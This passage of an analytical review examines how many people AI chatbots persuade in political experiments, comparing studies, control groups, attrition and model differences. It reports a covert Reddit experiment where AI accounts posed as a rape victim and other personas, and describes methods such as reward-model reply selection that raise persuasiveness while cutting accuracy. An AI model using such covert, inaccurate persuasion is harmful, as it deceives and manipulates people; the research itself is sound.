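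Chen and colleagues worded two of the three questions in the opposite direction, so that someone who ticks "agree" out of habit would not appear to have been persuaded. Hackenburg and colleagues averaged the answers to three questions, which reduces random error. But such an average has no natural cut-off between support and opposition, so a study of the share of people who can be persuaded needs at least one question with a clear yes or no. Researchers should publish that question and its cut-off before collecting data.

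In a before-and-after design, people who hear a chatbot argue about a question for ten minutes can easily guess what the study is about, because they answer the same question before and after. They may then give the answer that seems polite. The control group doesn't correct for this, because its members hear no argument and have nothing to guess. The problem affects comparisons between AI and human persuaders less, since the aim is equally obvious with either.

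One defence is to hide the issue among others, as Chen and colleagues did by also asking beforehand about gun rights, the death penalty, affirmative action and abortion. Another is to ask again long afterwards, when politeness towards the chatbot should have worn off. Hackenburg and colleagues did so five to ten months later and argue that lasting effects are hard to explain as people telling researchers what they wanted to hear. But AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 by then, so this argument applies only to the 1.9 points that remained. Forgetting, fading politeness or both could explain the 11-point drop.

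Researchers can also check whether participants are just being polite by giving them a choice that costs them money. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues let participants give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person compared with the control group. That is harder to dismiss as politeness than a rating on a scale, although people might still give up a few pence to please someone. A more direct test would be to tell a random half of the participants what result the researchers expect. If this doesn't move their answers towards that result, participants' guesses about what the researchers want can't explain much of the measured effect.

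### When to ask again, and who has left by then

Surveying participants right after the conversation finds the largest effect and loses the fewest people. A later survey measures something closer to what matters in most campaigns, but many participants never answer it. The control group needs the same follow-up on the same dates, because news changes opinions too.

When participants drop out, an experiment can show persuasion that didn't happen. Suppose a chatbot group and a control group each have 100 people, evenly split on a policy, and the chatbot persuades nobody but annoys 10 opponents of the policy into quitting. Of the 90 who remain, 50 support the policy, or 56 percent, compared with 50 percent in the control group, so the chatbot appears to have raised support by nearly 6 points.

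A standard check, called Lee bounds, removes people from the group that kept more of its participants until both groups have lost the same proportion. It does this twice, choosing whom to remove so that the effect is first as small as possible and then as large as possible. Here it removes 10 people from the control group. The effect is zero if all 10 are opponents and about 11 points if all 10 are supporters. The true effect lies in that range if the chatbot made some people leave but never made anyone stay who would otherwise have left. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, 3.5 to 5 percent of participants left before giving a final answer, and the rate differed between groups in two of the four experiments. Even at the lower bound, AI was more persuasive than humans.

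Chen and colleagues' first experiment had both kinds of loss. Immediately afterwards, 2.3 percent of answers were missing among people who talked to a chatbot posing as a teacher, against 0.2 percent in the control group. That difference could account for at most about 2 of the 16 points gained on tuition. Five weeks later, about a third of the participants had dropped out, in roughly equal proportions from every group. Those who returned had started with similar views across groups, so the groups could still reasonably be compared. But they were on average about two years older than the original sample, and a larger proportion were white, so the later figure describes slightly different people from the earlier one. To measure how much of an effect lasts, researchers should recalculate the immediate effect using only those who came back, as Hackenburg and colleagues did.

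### Which humans to compare with

Measuring the share of people AI can persuade requires a control group but not human persuaders. Human persuaders are needed to test whether AI adds anything to what campaigns can already do, and the result depends on which humans are chosen. These are the average shifts that human persuaders achieved, compared with the control group, in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, where AI achieved a shift of about 13 points.

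| Persuaders | Preparation | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | None | 4.7 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 points |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 points |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 points |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | About 16 hours of paid research, 7 of practice | 9.7 points |

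AI looks nearly three times as persuasive as the online workers, but less than one and a half times as persuasive as the coached debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to stop people from sending AI-written text, and they didn't tell participants whether their partner was a human or an AI. They also tested an AI that had to write at human speed and length. It tied with the coached debaters, so the AI's lead seems to come from how much it can write in the time available.

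Comparing an AI with a live human in the same chat window isolates the difference between human and machine. But campaigns mostly buy advertisements, so Chen and colleagues compared the AI with videos instead. Their first experiment used a three-minute talk by a teacher, chosen because it had a large effect in earlier research. They worried that this made the human side look too persuasive, since real advertisements run for 30 or 60 seconds, and used real campaign advertisements in the second experiment.

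Taking the figure for human persuasion from another study is risky. When Chen, Kalla and Le tested arguments against a higher minimum wage, a fault made the human video appear as a blank page. They moved the people who saw the blank page into the control group and took the video's effect, 9.7 points, from the 2025 study. Both samples came from Prolific and differed only slightly on average, yet weighting the older sample to match the newer one reduced the effect to 5.9 points. The chatbots' effect was 13.6 points, so the adjustment roughly doubled their lead, from about 4 points to about 8.

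### Ratings of how persuasive a text seems

Asking people whether a text is persuasive is easier than measuring whether it persuades them. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), a safety report on one of the company's models, describes a test based on such ratings. OpenAI collected posts and persuasive human replies from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, and had its models write their own replies. Evaluators graded how persuasive each reply was from 1 to 5, but OpenAI did not measure whether the replies changed the evaluators' own opinions. From 3,000 gradings, OpenAI calculated the chance that a random AI reply would score higher than a random human one. For o1 and three other models, it was roughly 80 to 90 percent, which OpenAI describes as the 80th to 90th percentile of humans.

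This percentile ranks texts and doesn't measure how many people they persuade. If the evaluators gave every AI reply a 4 and every human reply a 3, the AI would reach the 100th percentile whether its replies had persuaded half their readers or none. Chen and colleagues make the more basic objection that perceived and actual persuasiveness rarely correlate. Readers may admire an eloquent argument without changing their opinion, or change it because of a dull fact. Ratings can therefore overstate or understate persuasion, and may even rank the models in the wrong order.

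### AI models as voters

Another shortcut is to replace the participants with AI. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes a test in which 23 versions of various models tried to persuade a simulated voter, played by OpenAI's o4-mini, to support or oppose a ballot measure. Success rates ranged from 56.8 to 97.2 percent. These rates should be compared with a baseline of 50 percent, which the lab uses in its scoring. The researchers chose the target side at random, so a voter who ignored the arguments would end up on that side about half the time.

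Shanghai AI Lab ran a second test on both AI voters and people, using the same nine topics. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded with 93.7 percent of the AI voters and 63.1 percent of the people. The lab concludes that AI voters are easier to persuade and can't stand in for humans as they are, but suggests that they might after a correction, because the models' results follow a similar trend in both groups. That is doubtful, because of the nine models tested on both, GPT-4o came second with AI voters and second to last with people. Lowering every score by the same amount would still rank GPT-4o second.

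The 63.1 percent counts everyone who moved in the intended direction on a ten-point scale, even from 1 to 2, and the report describes no control group to show how many would have moved anyway. The figure therefore doesn't measure the share of people who can be swayed, either. About 15 percent of people moved the other way.

Simulated targets remain common because testing on them is fast and puts nobody at risk. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), the next edition, again pits models against each other and reports a 65.3 percent success rate for GPT-5.2. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) lists several other persuasion and manipulation benchmarks that rely on AI-generated conversations. Such tests can show whether a model will agree to manipulate someone or which tactics it tries, but not how many people would give in.

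### The covert experiment on Reddit

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a short write-up by University of Zurich researchers, describes a test of AI persuasion on people who didn't know about the experiment. The researchers ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView from November 2024 to March 2025 and randomly assigned each new post to one of three methods. In the first, the AI received only the post. In the second, it also received the author's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from their past posts. In the third, it imitated earlier successful comments. For each post, the system wrote 16 replies and an AI judge picked the best.

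On this forum, people who post award a "delta" to a reply that changes their view. The generic replies earned a delta 17 percent of the time, the personalised ones 18 percent and the imitative ones 9 percent, compared with about 3 percent for human comments.

None of these percentages is a swayable share, even for the forum:

- The authors had asked strangers to change their minds, which few voters do.
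- A delta can reward a small concession. In the write-up's own example, someone awards one for help in considering factors they had ignored.
- No random group of posts went without an AI reply, so nobody knows how many authors would have changed their view anyway after reading the human comments.
- The human comments came from people who chose which posts to answer. Random assignment covered only the three AI methods.
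- The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analysed 478, because authors or moderators had since deleted the rest.

The persuasion rate also depends on the denominator. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 137 deltas from 1,783 comments, or about 8 percent.

Linch may be right that laboratory tests understate what AI can do, but the two percentiles Linch cites as a sign of this measure different things. GPT-4o reached about the 78th percentile in OpenAI's test, which is the chance of getting a better grade than a human reply. It reached the 98th in the Zurich test, which ranks it among forum users by how often they earn deltas. Linch argues more convincingly that a test that lies to people without their consent is more realistic, because a hostile operator would do the same.

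The deception that made the experiment realistic also drew ethical objections. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the AI accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The forum bans AI-generated comments, and the researchers had not asked its members or moderators for permission. They apologised for breaking the rules but argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible, that they had checked each comment for harm, and that the subject was important enough to justify the study. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University feared lasting damage to a forum that depends on members trusting that they are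 talking to people. Swissinfo reported concern that profiling the users might also have broken data protection law.

According to iAfrica, the university's ethics committee had warned that the study would be "exceptionally challenging" and advised telling participants as much as possible. When the moderators complained, the university told them that the lead researcher had received a formal warning, but it declined to block publication because it considered the findings valuable and the risks minimal. The moderators then disclosed the experiment and the university's response in April 2025, and Reddit made formal legal demands. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes a university spokesperson as saying that the researchers had decided not to publish, and that the committee would review such studies more strictly and consult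 online communities beforehand.

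## How many people change their minds in experiments

In controlled experiments, chatbots have won over between about one in 70 and nearly one in three of the people counted. The low figure comes from an experiment on a US presidential election and includes everyone who talked to the chatbot. The high figure comes from one on a dispute over college fees and includes only people who initially held the opposing view. Much of the variation in published results comes from differences in the issue and in who is counted.

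### Candidates in three elections

Lin and colleagues asked 2,306 Americans to place themselves on a scale from 0, for Kamala Harris, to 100, for Donald Trump. Each participant then talked to a chatbot that argued for one of the two. The experiment took place in late summer 2024, and the typical conversation lasted about six minutes, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

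AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. It describes the first effect as roughly four times that of traditional advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020, which would make the second only about one and a half times that of an advertisement. In the peer-review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, the researchers concede that their effects were not much larger than those of advertisements, particularly in the United States. Chen, Kalla and Le also object that the advertising figures come from other experiments.

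Lin and colleagues also asked how people would vote if the election were held that day. Participants could pick either candidate, a third party or not voting. The researchers asked similar questions before national elections in Canada, where the main candidates were Mark Carney and Pierre Poilievre, and in Poland. The table gives vote shares calculated from the American and Canadian regressions, which adjust for people's earlier answers.

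| Candidate | Share after the candidate's own chatbot | Share after the rival's chatbot | Gap | Rise since before the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harris | 51.6% | 48.5% | 3.1 points | 2.1 points |
| Trump | 41.0% | 38.8% | 2.2 points | 1.4 points |
| Carney | 53.4% | 44.9% | 8.4 points | 5.0 points |
| Poilievre | 35.8% | 26.0% | 9.8 points | 7.2 points |

The popular figures for people who "flipped", one in 21 for Harris and one in 35 for Trump according to Briefly, are slightly higher than these rises. About 51 percent of participants had not planned to vote for Harris, and one in 21 of them is 2.4 percent of all participants. About 60 percent had not planned to vote for Trump, and one in 35 of them is 1.7 percent. Both figures fit the published results if they don't count the roughly three in a thousand participants who moved the other way. Subtracting those people leaves a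 net gain of about one in 24 for Harris and one in 43 for Trump.

A voter who "flipped" to Harris may have switched from Trump, or may have already preferred Harris but planned to stay at home. There were probably quite a few of the second kind. The chatbots were told to encourage their own side to vote, and each raised its supporters' stated likelihood of voting by about 2.5 points on a 100-point scale. They also tried to discourage the other side from voting, with no detectable effect. The rise in Harris's vote did not differ significantly between people who started as Harris supporters and those who started as Trump supporters. Lin and colleagues suggest that the chatbots mostly converted the other candidate's supporters and mobilised their own. The political scientist Lisa Argyle told Science News that the chatbot changes how warmly people feel about the opposing candidate without changing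 their view of their own.

The American figures are also uncertain. If half the participants talked to each chatbot, the rises of 2.1 percent and 1.4 percent represent only about 25 and 16 people. Everyone talked to one chatbot or the other, so there was no neutral control group, and some of the rise may be random change. The difference between the two chatbots' results is more reliable, but it combines their effects. If they were equally effective, each accounts for about half of the 3.1-point gap in Harris's vote.

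The chatbots were far more effective in Canada and Poland. The gap in candidate preference between people who talked to opposing chatbots was about 10 points in both countries, compared with 2.9 in the United States. There were 1,530 Canadian and 2,118 Polish participants, but the 10-point gaps come only from those who got the standard chatbot, about half of the Canadians and a smaller part of the Poles. The others got versions with restrictions or fewer instructions. (Carney's 5.0-point rise in the table appears to include a version that had to argue without facts.)

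David Rand of Cornell University, a senior author, told the news agency AFP that roughly one in 10 respondents in Canada and Poland switched, and about one in 25 in the United States. The News' *AI chatbots can influence voters* quotes him, including his caution that voting intentions are not votes. The peer-review file gives the 10 percent as a share of people who did not initially support the candidate, rather than of everyone who took part. The Canadian results fit that definition. Poilievre gained 7.2 points from the roughly 71 percent who had not planned to vote for him, and Carney gained 5.0 points from a little over half of the participants, so the chatbots won over about one in 10 of each group. As a share of all participants, the chatbots won over one in 14 for Poilievre and one in 20 for Carney. The American one in 25 falls between one in 21 and one in 35, so it probably leaves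 out initial supporters too.

In Poland, the result depended on the round of the election. For the first round, which had many candidates, the chatbots opened a gap of 9.5 points in the vote for Rafał Trzaskowski and 6.3 points in the vote for Karol Nawrocki. When the same participants imagined a runoff between the two men, the gaps were 11.4 and 13.3 points. Some supporters of minor candidates probably came to see Nawrocki more favorably but still preferred their first choice, so they would vote for him only in the runoff. The same conversation can therefore move twice as many votes under one voting system as under another.

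### A ballot measure on psychedelics

In the week before the 2024 election, Lin and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise some psychedelic drugs. It had 501 participants and, for people with strong views, a control group. Participants rated their support from 0 (strongly no) to 100 (strongly yes). These are the expected final ratings for three starting points, calculated from the published regressions:

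| Rating before | Without persuasion | After a "no" chatbot | After a "yes" chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | not tested | 22 |
| 50 | not tested | 39 | 62 |
| 100 | 99 | 93 | not tested |

People who start at zero can only move up, so they rise to about 7 even without hearing an argument. The chatbot therefore accounts for about 15 of the 22 points in the first row.

Fifteen points is a much larger shift than any in the presidential experiment, but a rating of 22 still means opposition. The supplement doesn't give the number of strong opponents who ended up above 50. An average shift of 15 points is consistent with any share from zero to about three in ten. The size of the shift is also uncertain because the experiment included only 99 strong opponents. The 95 percent confidence interval for the shift is 6 to 24 points.

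A small shift is more likely to change which side someone is on if they started near the middle. Someone who started at exactly 50 would be expected to end up on the "no" side after talking to one chatbot and on the "yes" side after talking to the other. Among the 193 people without strong views, the gap between the chatbots was 23 points. A campaign on a measure like this one would get most of its new votes from people like them.

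### British policies and human opponents

Earlier research gave little reason to expect AI to beat human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2023 meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of many others, which found that early AI systems were on average no more persuasive than people. An AI debating system described in 2021 could not match professional debaters. A 2025 experiment by Chen, Kalla and others found no significant difference in persuasiveness between a chatbot and a human on video. Newer studies had begun to suggest that AI could match or beat online workers, who are not professional persuaders.

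Between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues tested six AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI against stronger human opponents. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The AI shifted people's views by about 13 points on average, more than any group of humans did, including the coached debaters.

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments, and none exceeded AI's average. The most persuasive human, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, 4 points below AI's average. AI was also more persuasive than humans on all ten issues, by between 3.0 and 9.6 points. Its advantage seems to come from the number of factual claims it can make in a conversation.

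The study also counted people who changed sides. Of those who initially opposed the policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to humans, depending on the group. Some of the 48 percent would have changed sides without any persuasion, so the share that AI persuaded is lower. The paper's main text doesn't report how many opponents changed sides in the control group.

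A rough estimate is still possible. Every human group had some effect, so the share of the control group that crossed was probably below the lowest human figure, 24 percent. If so, AI caused between 24 and 48 percent of opponents to cross. The average shifts in opinion narrow this range. The weakest human group moved people by 4.7 points and the strongest by 9.7. If those are the groups where 24 and 34 percent crossed, each extra point of shift meant that about another 2 percent of opponents crossed, and about 15 percent would have crossed with no shift. Extrapolating from the weakest human group and AI instead gives about 10 percent. On these assumptions, subtracting the 10 to 15 percent who would have crossed anyway from AI's 48 percent leaves 33 to 38 percent of initial opponents persuaded by AI.

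The missing control rate matters less for comparing AI with humans. AI converted 16.5 percentage points more of the opponents than the human groups did on average, and subtracting the same control rate from both sides leaves that difference unchanged. The ratio does change, and the raw percentages understate it. They make AI look 1.4 to 2 times as good as humans at converting opponents. If 12 percent would have switched sides anyway, AI's share drops from 48 to 36 percent and the human groups' shares drop from between 24 and 34 percent to between 12 and 22 percent, which makes AI 1.6 to 3 times as good.

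### Comparing models

Chen, Kalla and Le provide the clearest estimates of the share of people persuaded, because they turned answers into a yes-or-no measure and subtracted the control group's result. In August 2025 they recruited 12,988 Americans and had four AI models argue either for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition or against raising the minimum wage to $15 an hour. The chatbots raised support for the tuition policy by 20.3 percentage points, winning over about one participant in five. On the minimum wage, they won over 13.6 percent, about one in seven.

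The chatbots shifted opinions by almost the same amount on both issues, an average of 0.57 points on a five-point scale for tuition and 0.52 for the minimum wage. The number of people who switched sides differed between the issues mostly because of participants' starting views. The average participant began close to the middle on tuition, at 2.8 out of 5, but clearly in favour of a higher minimum wage, at about 4.2.

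A 43-second video of a human advocate raised support for tuition by 13.5 points, about two-thirds as much as the chatbots did in conversations that could last more than eight minutes. A chatbot is the better choice for a campaign that can hold someone's attention that long, but most campaigns struggle to hold it for even 43 seconds.

All four models persuaded more people than the video did. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 persuaded the most on both issues, at 22.4 percent on tuition and 15.9 percent on the minimum wage. The figures were 20.9 and 14.1 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 19.0 and 11.7 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and 18.8 and 12.7 for xAI's Grok 4. The best model was only about 4 points ahead of the worst on each issue.

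In November 2025, Chen, Kalla and Le repeated the test on 6,157 people, using Grok 4 again alongside newer models. This time each chatbot argued against what the participant already believed. The table shows the percentage of each group that moved to the chatbot's side, minus the change in the control group.

| Participants' starting view | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
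| Against in-state tuition | 31.4% | 22.5% | 25.2% | 19.1% |
| For in-state tuition | 7.1% | 9.1% | 5.2% | 4.9% |
| Against a $15 minimum wage | 20.1% | 17.5% | 15.2% | 13.3% |
| For a $15 minimum wage | 16.2% | 14.0% | 13.4% | 10.2% |
| All four combined | 18.7% | 15.6% | 14.7% | 11.8% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first in three of the four groups, and Grok 4 came last in all of them. The order is fairly convincing, though many of the gaps are within the margin of error. The clearest gap is between Claude and Grok among opponents of in-state tuition, where their confidence intervals don't overlap.

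The choice of model mattered less than whom it had to persuade. Grok converted a larger share of the people who opposed tuition than Claude did of the people who supported it. A mediocre chatbot can sway more people on a favourable issue than an excellent one can on an unfavourable issue, and a government that worried only about the most persuasive model would miss this.

In the combined figures, Claude persuaded 22.4 percent on tuition in August and 18.7 percent in November. The drop doesn't show that Claude became less persuasive, because the two experiments were designed differently. The August experiment tested one side of each issue and let people start out neutral. The November experiment tested both sides and made everyone pick one at the start, which removed the people who are easiest to persuade. Across both experiments, the chatbots agreed to persuade in every recorded conversation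 but one.

### The results side by side

All the shares below come from answers people gave right after the conversation. The last column shows what each study subtracted, because this differed between studies and one subtracted nothing.

| Study | Position argued | Share of whom | Share won over | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Vote for Harris | Everyone | 2.1% | Their own earlier answers |
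| Lin and colleagues | Vote for Trump | Everyone | 1.4% | Their own earlier answers |
| Lin and colleagues | Vote for Harris | People not planning to | 4.8% (one in 21) | Their own earlier answers |
| Lin and colleagues | Vote for Trump | People not planning to | 2.9% (one in 35) | Their own earlier answers |
| Lin and colleagues | Vote for Poilievre | Everyone | 7.2% | Their own earlier answers |
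| Lin and colleagues | Vote for Nawrocki in a runoff | Everyone | 13.3% | People who met the rival's chatbot |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Ten British policies | Initial opponents | 48% | Nothing |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Ten British policies | Initial opponents | 16.5% | People who met a human persuader |
| Chen, Kalla and Le, August | For in-state tuition | Everyone | 20.3% | Control group |
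| Chen, Kalla and Le, August | Against a $15 minimum wage | Everyone | 13.6% | Control group |
| Chen, Kalla and Le, November (Claude) | For in-state tuition | Initial opponents | 31.4% | Control group |
| Chen, Kalla and Le, November (Claude) | Against in-state tuition | Initial supporters | 7.1% | Control group |

The second-to-last column averages about 14 percent, but that average isn't meaningful because some rows describe the same people twice. Others look different but record similar effects. For example, if 55 percent of a population opposed in-state tuition, converting 31.4 percent of those opponents would win over about 17 percent of everyone, close to the 20.3 percent in the August experiment. The Nawrocki row has the opposite problem, because it combines the effects of two chatbots.

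An average across the rows would mostly reflect how the issues were chosen, even if every row used the same denominator and the same kind of control group. The issues are not a random sample of what people disagree about. Researchers picked two partly because earlier studies had used them, debaters picked ten because they hoped to win, and the elections were the ones that happened to be scheduled at the time.

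It is better to use the rows that most resemble the case at hand. Suppose someone wants to estimate how many people a chatbot could win over in a referendum on an economic policy that 60 percent of voters oppose. The presidential rows are a poor guide, since voters have usually heard far more about Donald Trump than about the policy. The November results for people who opposed a policy at the start range from 13 to 31 percent, depending on the issue and the model. Multiplying by 0.6 gives 8 to 19 percent of everyone who has the conversation, if they are as willing to listen as paid participants.

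## Which issues, people and methods raise or lower the share

AI can produce the same average shift in opinion by moving a few people a long way or nearly everyone a little. If only a minority can be moved, perhaps because they are open-minded or gullible, a persuader has to find those people. If nearly everyone moves a little, it matters more to pick an issue on which many people are already close to changing sides.

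### Does nearly everyone move a little?

In *Persuasion in Parallel*, the political scientist Alexander Coppock (2019) argues that nearly everyone changes their views in response to persuasive information. In the experiments he collected, people's views moved in the same direction and by about the same amount, however far apart they started. An opinion article, a video advertisement or a summary of research typically moved them by about 5 percentage points.

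One of these experiments used a newspaper article in which Senator Rand Paul called for a single income tax rate of 14.5 percent. The article was long and complicated and offered little evidence, so it seemed unlikely to change many minds. Coppock and two colleagues tested it on about 1,000 online workers and on policy professionals such as journalists, lawyers and political staff in Washington. Among people who hadn't read it, Democrats and Republicans differed by more than 1 point on a seven-point scale in the online sample and by about 2.5 points among the professionals. In both samples, reading it moved both parties towards the flat tax by between half a point and a full point, and the gap between them stayed about the same.

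According to Coppock, information may move one group 3 points and another 5, but it rarely pushes some people towards a position while pushing others away. None of the experiments in the book found such a backlash, although Coppock thinks it has probably happened elsewhere. If backlash is as rare with chatbots, the true persuasion rate is usually close to the lowest figure in the range that Jun and Lee's method gives.

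An argument can anger people and still persuade them slightly, though their anger is easy to mistake for backlash. In Coppock's example, someone argues with an uncle about a border wall and comes away furious with him but slightly more willing to spend money on other border security. Similarly, a user who calls a chatbot biased and insulting may have moved a few points toward its position.

Long-running polls give some support to Coppock's argument. Between 2001 and 2017, support for same-sex marriage rose in all 19 groups of Americans that the Pew Research Center tracked, by 2.1 points a year among Democrats and 1.2 among Republicans. Abortion is an exception, as Democrats and Republicans held almost identical views on it in the 1970s and 1980s but have moved apart since. Coppock points out that many people may have changed parties to match their views on abortion, rather than changed their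 views to match their party. Polls can't settle this, because pollsters interview different people each time and don't control which messages each group hears.

If people move by similar amounts, the share who change sides depends mostly on how many start near the dividing line. Suppose that on an obscure zoning rule, 12 percent of people start within 5 points below the line and another 10 percent start between 5 and 10 points below it. On abortion, each of those figures is 2 percent. A message that moves everyone 5 points wins over 12 percent of people on zoning and 2 percent on abortion. One that moves everyone 10 points wins over 22 percent and 4 percent. Doubling the message's effect roughly doubles the share, but switching from abortion to zoning makes it five or six times as large. In this example, the people who change sides started closer to the line and are no more gullible than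 anyone else.

Treating everyone as moving by the same amount is only an approximation, partly because people who already agree have little room to move. In the British experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, chatbots moved people by 9.4 points on average, but those who initially disagreed by 15.2 points. Even so, a strong opponent usually starts too far away to end up agreeing.

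### Unfamiliar issues, famous candidates and party loyalty

New information tends to change people's views more when they know little about the subject. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* cites research on the 2020 US presidential election in which voters were easier to persuade with information about the candidate they knew less about. An unfamiliar issue can raise the share because people move further and because more of them probably start near the middle.

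Chatbots also seem to move people further on policies than on candidates. Lin and colleagues tested opposing chatbots in each country. If the two sides were equally effective, each chatbot moved candidate preference by about 1.5 points in the United States and 5 points in Canada and Poland, well below the 9.4 points for British policies. One likely reason is that people judge a candidate on many things at once, so a voter can accept a chatbot's argument about Donald Trump's tax plans and still vote against him for other reasons.

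That comparison is rough, because the experiments took place in different countries and used different models and questions. Nobody has randomly assigned voters to discuss either a candidate or a policy under otherwise identical conditions. A candidate's fame may also matter more than whether the discussion is about a candidate or a policy, since the effects were over three times as large in Canada and Poland as in the United States.

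Party loyalty affects people's starting opinions more than how far those opinions move. Democrats moved towards the flat tax even though a Republican senator had proposed it. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, cite other research in which policy information remained just as persuasive when it conflicted with cues from people's own party. Open hostility is a bigger obstacle. They describe an experiment by Kim on the Affordable Care Act, a US health insurance law, in which information normally changed opinions by 6 percentage points. The effect fell to 3 points when people were first reminded of their party loyalties and then given rudely worded information.

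These patterns help rank issues, but they don't predict the share on a new issue very precisely. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had chatbots discuss housing policy and 15 other political questions with Americans. Opinions moved by an average of 8.4 points, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.5 to 16.3 because the movement varied so much between issues and between their two studies. Their before-and-after figures also include some change that would have happened without persuasion. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) also found large differences between studies, and suggests that the subject and the amount of interaction may explain them.

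### Which people move further

In the experiments that compared AI with canvassers and debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues checked whether 14 demographic, political and psychological characteristics of the participants affected AI's lead over human persuaders. Only participants' initial view of the position and their knowledge of the issue made a reliable difference. AI led by 8.7 points among people who were fairly opposed at the start and by 3.7 points among those who were fairly favourable. It led by 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and by 5.4 points among those who knew more.

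AI had a statistically significant lead in 45 of the 49 subgroups, ranging from 3.3 to 9.0 points. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that only a small minority, made up of one kind of person, can be persuaded. However, these figures measure AI's lead rather than its full effect, so they don't directly show who is easiest to persuade.

Trust in AI may matter too. Orchinik and Rand cite two earlier studies in which people who distrusted AI were less persuaded by talking to it. But these people may also differ from others in many other ways, such as knowing more about politics or being more stubborn in general. Coppock warns that a trait that predicts how far people's views move may only be a marker for the real cause. To find out whether distrust itself makes people harder to persuade, researchers have to change it in randomly chosen people, as DiGiuseppe and Robison did.

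### Training, instructions and size

Before comparing AI with debaters, several of the same researchers studied what makes one chatbot more persuasive than another. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025) describes three experiments with 76,977 participants (42,357 different people, since some took part more than once), 19 models and 707 political issues. British adults talked to a chatbot for an average of nine minutes. The researchers randomly varied the model, its training, its instructions and whether it had information about the participant.

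The table gives the main results. The last column estimates how many people each gain would move across the dividing line, assuming that everyone moves by the same amount and that 1.5 percent of people start on each point of the scale just below the line. On a polarised issue, the numbers would be much smaller.

| Change to the chatbot | Extra shift | Extra people won over, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
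| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 points | 5.3 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.3 points | 3.5 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 points | 3.4 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 points | 2.4 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply (commercial models) | 0.6 points | 0.9 |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 points | 0.6 |
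| Training on earlier persuasive conversations | 0.3 points (not significant) | 0.4 |

The largest gain came from post-training, the further training a company gives a model after it has learned from a huge body of text. The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size, and OpenAI has not disclosed exactly how their post-training differed. A model can therefore become much more persuasive between updates while keeping its name, so an estimate of the share of people it can persuade should specify the version.

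Model size affected persuasion less than many people had feared. When the researchers gave models of different sizes identical post-training, each tenfold increase in computing power added about 1.8 points to the persuasive effect. They found no reliable link between size and persuasion among the commercial models, whose makers had post-trained them in different ways. The newer version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok 3, although the last two probably used several times as much computing power.

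The researchers also tried two ways of training chatbots to persuade. Training them to copy about 9,000 successful conversations made no detectable difference. Adding a second model, called a reward model, worked better. It predicted how much each of at least 12 possible replies would change the person's mind, and the chatbot sent the one with the largest predicted effect. With this method, a version of Llama that can run on a laptop was about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Restrictions on the largest commercial models therefore won't stop everyone who wants a persuasive chatbot.

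Simple instructions helped about as much as the reward model did. A chatbot told to provide facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for one told only to be as persuasive as possible. Some well-known psychological techniques did worse than the instruction just to be persuasive, including moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's views before arguing. Both may work better for human persuaders, who can seem more sincere when they ask about someone's feelings.

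Combining the best methods had a larger effect. The researchers used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations they expected to be most persuasive, without using the results of those conversations. In that group, opinions moved by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. If every opponent moved by that average, all those who started above about 24 would switch sides. The true share could be lower or higher, because the study reports average shifts and not how many people switched.

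### More persuasive and less accurate

The methods that made chatbots more persuasive usually made them less accurate. An AI fact-checker with web access rated 81 percent of the chatbots' claims as accurate, and its ratings matched those of professional fact-checkers fairly closely. But when the newer GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78 to 62 percent. It also made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10. As a result, it made roughly ten inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about two under other instructions.

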